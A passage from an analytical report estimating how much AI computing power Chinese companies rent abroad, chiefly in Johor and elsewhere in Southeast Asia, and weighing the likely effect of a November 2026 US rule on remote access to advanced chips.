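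These additions are hard to reconcile with the other two ChinaTalk figures. If the sites added 0.7 million in ten months, rented compute should have grown by more than the 0.2 million difference between the April simulation and the November model. Either most of the additions came before April, or the April simulation already included capacity still under construction.

The tracking is weakest on who the tenants are. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which it doesn't name but describes as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this is probably ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Large campuses are also easier to track than a few hundred chips in a neocloud's server room, so the 94% figure may overstate Johor's share of the renting.

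| Estimate | Date | What it counts | H100-equivalents | Range or share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply count | April 2026 | Remote access, including clusters that Chinese companies built abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million; 36% of the total |
| ChinaTalk, demand estimate | April 2026 | All Chinese AI compute, wherever it is | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million; no rented share |
| King, lower bound | May 2026 | Reported rentals | 0.67 million | – |
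| King, upper bound | May 2026 | Everything commercially available to rent | 9 million | – |
| Institute for Progress, according to ServerNews | October 2026 | Remote access in 2026 | 1 million | 22% of 4.6 million |
| The same study's forecast | October 2026 | Remote access at the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32% of 8.8 million |
| Epoch AI's site data, according to ChinaTalk | January–October 2026 | Growth at Johor and Batam sites with probable Chinese tenants | +0.7 million | – |
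| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | Rented compute usable for frontier training | 1.2 million | A third of that category |

Excluding King's upper bound, the estimates for 2026 range from about 0.7 to 1.2 million. Their closeness is only modest support for them, because they share some of the same evidence. ChinaTalk and King both relied on public reports, so both would have missed a large rental that no journalist or researcher had found.

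### The documented cases

Only a few rentals have published chip counts. The table converts them at Epoch AI's rate of about 2.5 H100s per B200.

| Customer | Provider and place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data center in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | About 5,800, if B200s | Reported in use |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider, near Osaka | 15,000 B200 | 37,500 | Deal reported in December 2025 |
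| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 | 90,000 | Reported as a plan |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | Up to 100,000, type unknown | 100,000 if H100s, 250,000 if B200s | Canceled in 2026 |

Without the canceled contract, the table adds up to about 133,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% of ChinaTalk's April estimate. Most of that estimate therefore comes from clusters whose size analysts had to infer, most importantly ByteDance's capacity at Oracle, and from the multiplier for undiscovered rentals.

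The Carnegie Endowment (2026) values Tencent's Japanese deal at $1.2 billion. Tencent later signed a five-year lease with Oracle worth around $7 billion, according to Massoudi's *Oracle cancela acuerdo de US$ 7.000 millones con Tencent*, a Financial Times article in Spanish translation. Oracle canceled the lease after US officials raised concerns. Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also urged Tencent to support Chinese chips. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026).

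Neither company disclosed which chips the contract covered. Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) passes on a calculation by Tom's Hardware that the price came to about $1.60 per chip-hour:

$7 billion / (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60.

That is less than the $1.91 it cost to own and run an H100 at full use in the earlier example. Oracle surely buys its hardware more cheaply than the small buyer in that example, but a B200 costs considerably more than an H100. If the reported value is right, the contract probably covered older chips, involved fewer than 100,000 chips, or allowed for a build-up over several years. An analyst who added 250,000 H100-equivalents for this lease in October would have had to remove them in November, and may have been wrong to add them at all.

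Reports on ByteDance and Aolani, a Singapore-based company, show how easily a rental can be mistaken for a purchase. AInauten's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* names ByteDance as the buyer in its headline, but its text, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says Aolani buys the hardware directly from Nvidia for a system that will cost more than $2.5 billion. ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, reports that the servers come through Aivres, a US-registered affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, and that Aolani rents the computing power to ByteDance. Both articles identify Aolani as the buyer, but they disagree about the supplier.

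ByteDance's larger arrangement is with Oracle, which supplies it from several data centers in Malaysia, according to Massoudi. There is no confirmed chip count for this arrangement or for Alibaba's training in Southeast Asia, although the Financial Times's sources were fairly specific about the latter. Jacobs describes leased clusters, owned and run by non-Chinese operators, that handle part of the large-scale training for Alibaba's Qwen models and ByteDance's Doubao.

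Chinese developers differ in how much they rely on renting, which a national total can't show. DeepSeek had accumulated enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans to train its models in China, according to Jacobs's sources. Lin quotes a consultant in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* who thinks that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on data centers abroad.

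The models themselves offer some indirect evidence. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Chinese companies can't lawfully buy Blackwell chips, so the labs must have rented or smuggled them, but the signs don't show which.

### How rented compute compares with owned and smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's April count allows a comparison of all the sources of supply on one basis.

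| Source of compute | Median, H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

The figures in the first two rows are the most reliable because companies report chip sales in their accounts. Most of the uncertainty about Chinese-made chips comes from converting their performance into H100 equivalents.

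Smuggling is almost as hard to measure as renting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations of the same quantity.

The first calculation uses indictments and investigative reports collected by Epoch AI, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate supply chains or disappeared. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

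Epoch AI lowered these numbers because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised them to account for undetected smuggling. Drawing partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, but allowed for rates from 10% to 80%. The resulting median was 530,000.

The second calculation estimates sales from dealers who resell the chips in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave a total of 700,000 chips. But the assumed sales per dealer normally ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, so this calculation is no more certain than the first.

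Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, roughly a third of its total for China's compute, which excludes what Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million rented H100-equivalents would lower the smuggled share to a little under a quarter. By the median estimates, Chinese companies rented more than they smuggled, but the two ranges overlap so much that the reverse is possible.

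Peak speed also doesn't show differences in what each kind of compute can do, and ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* cautions that a single total is incomplete. A rented cluster usually comes with the provider's engineers and the manufacturer's support. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, which may make it hard to run thousands of them together, and the April count left open how well Huawei's chips and software perform. One million rented H100-equivalents may therefore be more useful for training than one million from smuggled or Huawei chips.

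Chinese companies have also tried to own more chips abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licenses to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a congressional disclosure of 19 November that ChinaTalk describes. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so approval would have added about as much owned compute abroad as Chinese companies were already renting. King reports that licenses inside China limited each customer to 75,000 H200s, fewer chips than Tencent had agreed to rent in its contract with Oracle.

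### What the available records leave out

Cloud providers know how much each customer rents, but they don't publish it. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what percentage of their computing power served customers headquartered in China, and none would say. The Institute for Progress, quoted by iG, says that the Chinese customers disclose very little and that some rent through intermediaries.

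Nvidia's sales records don't show how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. When Aolani orders chips, the buyer is in Singapore, the hardware goes to Malaysia and the user is a Chinese company. The sale could reasonably be attributed to any of the three countries, but only attributing it to China would reflect Chinese demand. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China for the six months to 26 July 2026, 7% of its total, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*, a Vietnamese account of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Culper Research, a short seller, put the share with links to China above 20% in the previous financial year. Short sellers profit when a company's share price falls, so Culper had an incentive to give a high figure. The two figures also cover different periods, and neither separates rented chips from smuggled ones.

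Data center operators often announce leases, so leases are easier to find than customers, but a lease shows how much capacity a customer has reserved, not how much it uses. According to the Carnegie Endowment, much of the region's compute will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. Some of the data centers they have reserved won't have chips yet. For instance, ServerNews reports that ByteDance's planned capacity in Johor will reach 960 megawatts by 2027.

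Before the November rule, SemiAnalysis predicted that the largest Chinese cloud companies would double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies a starting level just below 2 gigawatts. At OpenAI's ratio of about 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that starting level would equal up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, 50% more than ChinaTalk's November figure. Empty data center halls, older hardware and ordinary internet services could explain the difference. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* notes that Malaysian data centers also run social media and online shops.

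A Chinese company's presence at a data center doesn't show that it rents the chips there. Natixis estimates that 84% of data centers in Southeast Asia use colocation, where tenants bring their own servers. It classifies 32% of the operating capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as China-linked, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. These percentages cover data center capacity of every kind, so they don't show what share of AI chips is China-linked.

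Some Chinese companies run their own data centers in the region. iG counts six Alibaba data centers in Malaysia, the newest opened on 19 November 2026. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Such a site looks the same from outside whether its hardware is owned or rented. Chips that Alibaba buys for its site are owned hardware, while servers it leases from a Malaysian firm and installs there are rented.

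Financing can make renting even harder to distinguish from owning. If a customer pays for hardware that another company holds on its behalf, the customer may bear most of the risks of ownership under a contract labeled a rental. Singapore filings show that an Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company with links to Megaspeed, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The filings don't establish that the money bought chips or that Alibaba used any.

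Megaspeed's chips could count toward two of the estimates. Epoch AI's calculation includes the 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find as possibly smuggled. Any of the remaining 86,000 that served Chinese customers over a network would count as rented compute. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China. The US government added it and six related companies to its trade blacklist on 24 November 2026.

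Rentals inside the United States are the least visible, because the chips need no export license that would leave a record. Counting sites doesn't help much either, because an American cloud company serves many customers from the same buildings, while a large campus in Johor may have one main tenant whom outsiders can guess. ChinaTalk's April simulation included a range for American data centers, but only the providers could measure how much Chinese companies rent there.

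## How far the rules caused the shift to renting

Chinese companies rented roughly a million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, after four years of US limits on what they could buy. The order of events suggests that the limits caused the renting, but American developers also rent on a large scale, and they face no ban on buying. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware, accounted for 48% of the compute that the five leading US labs used at the end of 2025. Without the limits, some Chinese developers would probably still have rented, though perhaps from Alibaba in Hangzhou instead of a data center in Johor.

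### The move offshore after April 2025

The most direct evidence comes from people in the industry. They say Chinese companies steadily moved more training abroad after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to Techzine's summary of a Financial Times report.

The H20 was a weak chip for training, so losing it would be an odd reason to move training out of China. The loss could still have had that effect indirectly, because a company that had planned to serve its users with new H20s might have had to use better chips for that, leaving fewer for training. Nvidia's B200 also began to ship in large numbers in 2025, and Chinese companies could rent it but not buy it. If the B200 drew them abroad, the US rules were still responsible, but mainly the older limits on the best chips rather than the April letter about the H20.

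Growth also played a part, since demand for training capacity was rising faster than China's own infrastructure could meet it, according to Techzine. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans, kept its training in China, as one would expect if a lack of chips drove the others abroad. However, one unusually well-prepared company is a weak comparison group.

The shift also began before 2025. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as demand fell in China, but those imports include smuggled chips and chips for other customers. Clearer evidence of the motive comes from the Carnegie Endowment, which found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries.

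### What ByteDance and Alibaba wanted to buy

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on license applications for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. According to the Russian article *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026), the data covered 54 applications for more than 3.4 million chips. BIS approved 21 of them, for 879,868 chips, denied one, returned nine without acting on them and was still reviewing 23.

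Five of the nine returned applications were for ByteDance's and Alibaba's own sites in Southeast Asia. Nvidia had filed them as the exporter. They covered about 1.12 million chips, a third of the total, with 610,000 for Alibaba and 508,000 for ByteDance.

The January rule may explain the returns, since BIS had limited its case-by-case review to end users in China or Macau.

The applications suggest that the two companies wanted to own chips in the region where they were renting them, which supports the idea that the ban on buying was one reason they rented. The applications also suggest that the companies had reasons to be in Southeast Asia apart from that ban, since the January rule had made it easier to get a license for chips in China.

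It is unclear how strong a preference for owning this shows. At the per-chip price of an H100 server, 1.12 million chips would cost about $40 billion, but applying for them doesn't commit the customer to buying any. A company that expects officials to cut its request may also ask for more than it wants. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips in all and got approval for 75,000.

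Rents rose sharply in early 2026, which made owning chips more attractive everywhere, including for companies that faced no ban. So wanting to own chips in the spring of 2026 doesn't show that ByteDance would have bought them instead of renting in 2024. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the H200s would have replaced rented chips or added to them. If the companies wanted them in addition to rented chips, the applications are weak evidence of why they rented.

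### Other reasons to compute abroad

Several other causes could have produced some of the same renting, but they predict different dates and places.

| Explanation | When renting abroad should grow | Where it should grow |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on buying | After October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025 | Wherever providers can legally get the restricted chips |
| Service to users abroad | With foreign sales, at no particular date | Near those users |
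| Power and land in Johor | As sites open, for tenants of any nationality | Johor |
| Worldwide chip shortage | Mainly in 2026 | Wherever a provider has chips |
| Beijing's pressure against Nvidia | From mid-2025 | Outside mainland China |
| General preference for renting | Gradually, as in the United States | Mostly in China |

The need to serve foreign users could explain the choice of Southeast Asia, which is a large market for Chinese apps. It doesn't explain training there well, because training doesn't have to take place near users.

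Johor has cheap electricity, good connections to submarine cables and 16 of Malaysia's 27 new data centers, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Companies that face no chip ban also invest in Malaysia. The Straits Times reports that the United States was the country's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China, though those figures appear to cover all industries. Cheap power can explain why a Chinese company chose Johor over Singapore, but it is a less convincing reason to leave China, which matches or beats the United States in access to energy, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

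The chip shortage came too late to have started the shift to renting. In October 2025, months after the reported move offshore began, a one-year H100 contract still cost only $1.70 an hour. The shortage later made renting less attractive, although it could have sent some customers to providers that already had chips.

Pressure from Beijing is the most serious rival explanation for the shift to renting in 2026. *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (Business Day, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities had in recent months barred technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. The authorities relented in July 2026 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (The Star, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received 10,000 H200s each, according to a Financial Times report cited in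 *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026).

Even then, most of the chips the United States had licensed for the two companies had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong was the obvious place for them, but it can't supply enough power, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* from Tom's Hardware.

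Beijing's pressure can't explain renting before mid-2025, and on its own it would lead companies to move chips abroad whether or not they owned them. But combined with the US rules, it explains the pattern of 2026 fairly well. Beijing made it hard for ByteDance to install its own H200s in China, and Washington made it hard to install them in Malaysia. Renting chips in Malaysia avoided both obstacles, at least until November.

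The two governments' restrictions also prevented a useful test of whether US limits were the main cause. If they were, renting should have declined once BIS began licensing H200s. But no licensed chip had shipped by 11 May, and sales stayed small after that. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of H200 revenue from China in the three months to October, according to Business Today. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number BIS had approved.

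A general preference for renting matters most for start-ups. Moonshot, like OpenAI, would probably have rented most of its chips even without the US rules. The rules may have changed which company it rented from and where the chips were, but not whether it rented. ByteDance and Alibaba are more like Google, with their own data centers and the money to fill them with chips, so their rentals abroad are better evidence that the rules moved companies from owning to renting.

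The evidence suggests that the US limits were a major cause of offshore training on advanced Nvidia chips. Six leading Chinese models show signs of Blackwell use, and companies would not have needed those chips if they had used data centers abroad only for cheap land or to serve foreign customers. The evidence that the limits caused Chinese companies' overall use of data centers in the region is much weaker.

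### The missing figures for a replacement share

The replacement share compares extra rentals with lost owned capacity, and neither is known. Estimates of rented compute in 2026 range from about 0.7 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The extra rentals would be about 0.18 million H100-equivalents if the rules caused a quarter of the lower estimate, and 1.2 million if they caused all of the higher one.

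How much owned capacity Chinese companies lost is even less certain. It could be the 1.12 million chips in the returned applications, or all 3.4 million that exporters sought permission to sell. If, without controls, Chinese companies would have bought a quarter of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, subtracting their legal purchases gives a loss of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

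| Owned capacity lost | Share with 0.18 million extra rentals | Share with 1.2 million extra rentals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 million | 16% | 107% |
| 3.4 million | 5% | 35% |
| 4.5 million | 4% | 27% |

A result above 100% suggests that the returned applications are too small a base. They leave out chips for sites in China, purchases that the rules had prevented in earlier years, and all of the Blackwell generation. In the other two rows, the share is between 4% and 35%, which suggests that renting replaced only a minority of the lost chips. This conclusion is weak because one row depends on requests that may be inflated and the other on an assumed market share.

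Companies' internal budgets from before October 2022 would show what they planned to buy and rent without the rules, particularly if the budgets listed planned capacity in the companies' own data centers separately from capacity at outside providers.

### Events since the November rule

Oracle reportedly cancelled its 100,000-chip lease to Tencent shortly before BIS issued the remote-access rule. Reports attribute the cancellation to concerns that US officials raised with the company, so it is better evidence of political pressure than of the rule's effect. Oracle may still have expected the rule, because The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had revealed the plans by late August.

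Banks reacted fastest after the announcement, stopping work on a $480 million loan to Aolani, the Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. Bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out or not joining, and some described the loan as dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*. Aolani said it was working with regulators and would deliver the project in compliance with the rule.

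Within days Moonshot walked away from a $150 million contract for Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), citing The Information, adds that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half in advance, when 15% is typical. The report gives no number of chips. If the contract ran for five years at $2.90 per chip-hour, roughly the cost of owning a B300, it would have covered

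$150 million / ($2.90 × 8,760 × 5) ≈ 1,180 chips.

That is well above the limit, which 333 of the older B200s are enough to reach. A higher price would mean fewer chips, and a shorter contract would mean more.

Nvidia reportedly went further than the BIS rule, which imposed a license requirement in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia but not a ban. According to the Financial Times, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, the company told server makers to stop shipping to those four countries. With the 90-day period already running, a cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for a license. BIS published guidance on 1 December, which left operators that need a license 78 days to obtain one.

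Governments also responded quickly. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. But Malaysia's trade minister told data center operators on 18 November to comply, AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports.

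Investors expected the rule to hurt. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company exposed to the data-center boom, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Investors traded on that expectation, but the fall in share price doesn't measure the rule's actual effect.

The canceled and paused deals all concern capacity that Chinese companies had not yet used. None of the reports describes a provider switching off a running cluster, and existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get their licenses. The rule has therefore disrupted plans, but there is no evidence yet that Chinese companies have less computing power than before.

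One possible exception is a delay at Zhipu, a Chinese developer that had been expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. Lin cites a Reuters source who thought the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. But Zhipu should have finished most of the training for a November release before the rule took effect on the 19th, so the original delay probably has another cause.

### How much delay the rule could cause

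ChinaTalk measures the rule's possible effect in months of compute delay. If Chinese companies would have reached a given amount of frontier compute in March without the rule but reach it in September instead, the delay is six months. ChinaTalk's model counts installed capacity in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including rentals abroad. It doesn't measure the delay in Chinese AI models' progress, which ChinaTalk expects to be shorter because developers can learn from competitors' models or steal them.

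By the end of 2028, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month of delay. How much it will stop is the model's largest unknown and accounts for about half of the spread in its results. ChinaTalk says this depends on scope, license approvals and leakage. A simple way to combine them is

share stopped = share covered × (1 − share licensed) × (1 − share leaked),

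where leakage means capacity that reaches Chinese companies even though the rule should have stopped it. The percentages below are illustrations, with 1.1 months of delay for every 10 points.

| Case | Covered | Licensed | Leaked | Stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 95% | 10% | 10% | 77% | 8.5 months |
| Moderate licensing and leakage | 95% | 25% | 20% | 57% | 6.3 months |
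| The same, with a broad exemption | 50% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 3.3 months |
| Broad exemption, many licenses, more leakage | 50% | 70% | 30% | 11% | 1.2 months |

In ChinaTalk's view, the rule legally covers nearly all the visible rented frontier compute, but the exemption for recommender systems could change that. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, and the exemption permits using chips to recommend videos. If BIS accepted that most of this customer's chips did nothing else, the share of compute covered would drop sharply. However, the revenue figure doesn't show how the customer uses its chips.

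A provider in Johor can't tell from past licensing whether BIS will approve its application, refuse it or leave it pending past the deadline. BIS had approved only about a quarter of the H200 and MI325X chips that exporters asked to sell (the source of the 25% in the table), but it had approved 21 of the 22 applications it had decided.

Politics could affect approvals as well. Nvidia's lawyer passed on Alibaba's and ByteDance's edits to the proposed conditions for H200 sales to US agencies, according to a congressional summary reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It isn't clear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of them. Global News reports that President Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and Commerce departments over enforcement, and suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on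 chip exports to protect relations with China.

Megaspeed's case shows how long leakage can last. The company reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts from Bridge Data Centres in Malaysia, enough for about 62,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had smuggled chips into China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, but the US government blacklisted it only in November 2026, after confirming a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

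In April 2026 Nvidia applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed, according to Dhar in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*. Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as low in every license application. If providers do the same in their rental applications, officials will have to find the risky ones themselves. Other governments can then help, as Malaysia did after the blacklisting when it told data centers not to host or serve the listed companies.

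ChinaTalk's estimate of a month per 10 points can be checked roughly. Suppose total compute grows by a constant factor g each year and rented chips make up a share s of it. Stopping a share r of the rentals then causes a delay of

12 × ln(1 / (1 − s × r)) / ln g months.

If a third of frontier compute is rented, 10% of that is stopped, and frontier compute grows by a factor of 1.9 a year (the Institute for Progress's forecast for all Chinese AI compute in 2027), the delay is about 0.6 months. At the same growth rate, a delay of 1.1 months would require about 57% of frontier compute to be rented. ChinaTalk may expect rentals to grow faster than other compute until 2028, or total frontier compute to grow more slowly. If neither happens, all the delays in the table are too long.

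### Where the demand could go

In theory, data centers in the United States are the simplest alternative, because the rule doesn't cover them. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this, so a Chinese company that signed a long contract in Virginia could later lose access. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times say Chinese companies are looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious Chinese ties. The insiders consider such deals risky and doubt that anyone will find clusters large enough to train new models.

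Beijing favors Chinese chips as the alternative. Replacing 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents would take about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips running at their rated speed, roughly 2.4 times as many as Chinese companies had acquired by ChinaTalk's April count. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, and Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western developers.

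The November rule also makes some Chinese-designed chips harder to get. It ended a procedure that let foreign factories self-certify that certain chips for Chinese designers needed no license. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung, which make chips for other companies, have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, among others. Some companies that lose access to rented Nvidia chips may therefore also wait longer for the chips they design themselves.

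H200s could fill a larger part of the gap. Measured by peak speed, the 880,000 chips that BIS approved by May equal almost three quarters of the rented frontier compute. But Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, including those with licenses. If Nvidia resumed shipments and Beijing consented, the chips could offset much of the compute lost to the rental rule.

Smuggling would have to grow a great deal to do the same. By Epoch AI's median estimate, all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 provide little more than half as much computing power as the rented frontier compute. Insiders told Hindustan Times that China has several large clusters built with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but far too few to meet demand for training. Higher prices would attract more smugglers, but the Megaspeed case may make honest suppliers more careful.

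Developers can also get more from the chips they have. Moonshot attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture. Learning from American models' outputs also saves computing power, but Anthropic and OpenAI say they have disrupted unauthorized attempts, including some that they linked to Moonshot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin, says losing access to those outputs mainly slows updates between major releases, while losing computing power affects the large initial training runs. Better methods therefore only partly make up for lost computing power, and developers would have adopted many of them without the rule.

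A person familiar with Moonshot's operations expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if the company loses all its overseas computing power. The rule doesn't cut off all of that access, since it still allows small rentals and BIS may license larger ones.
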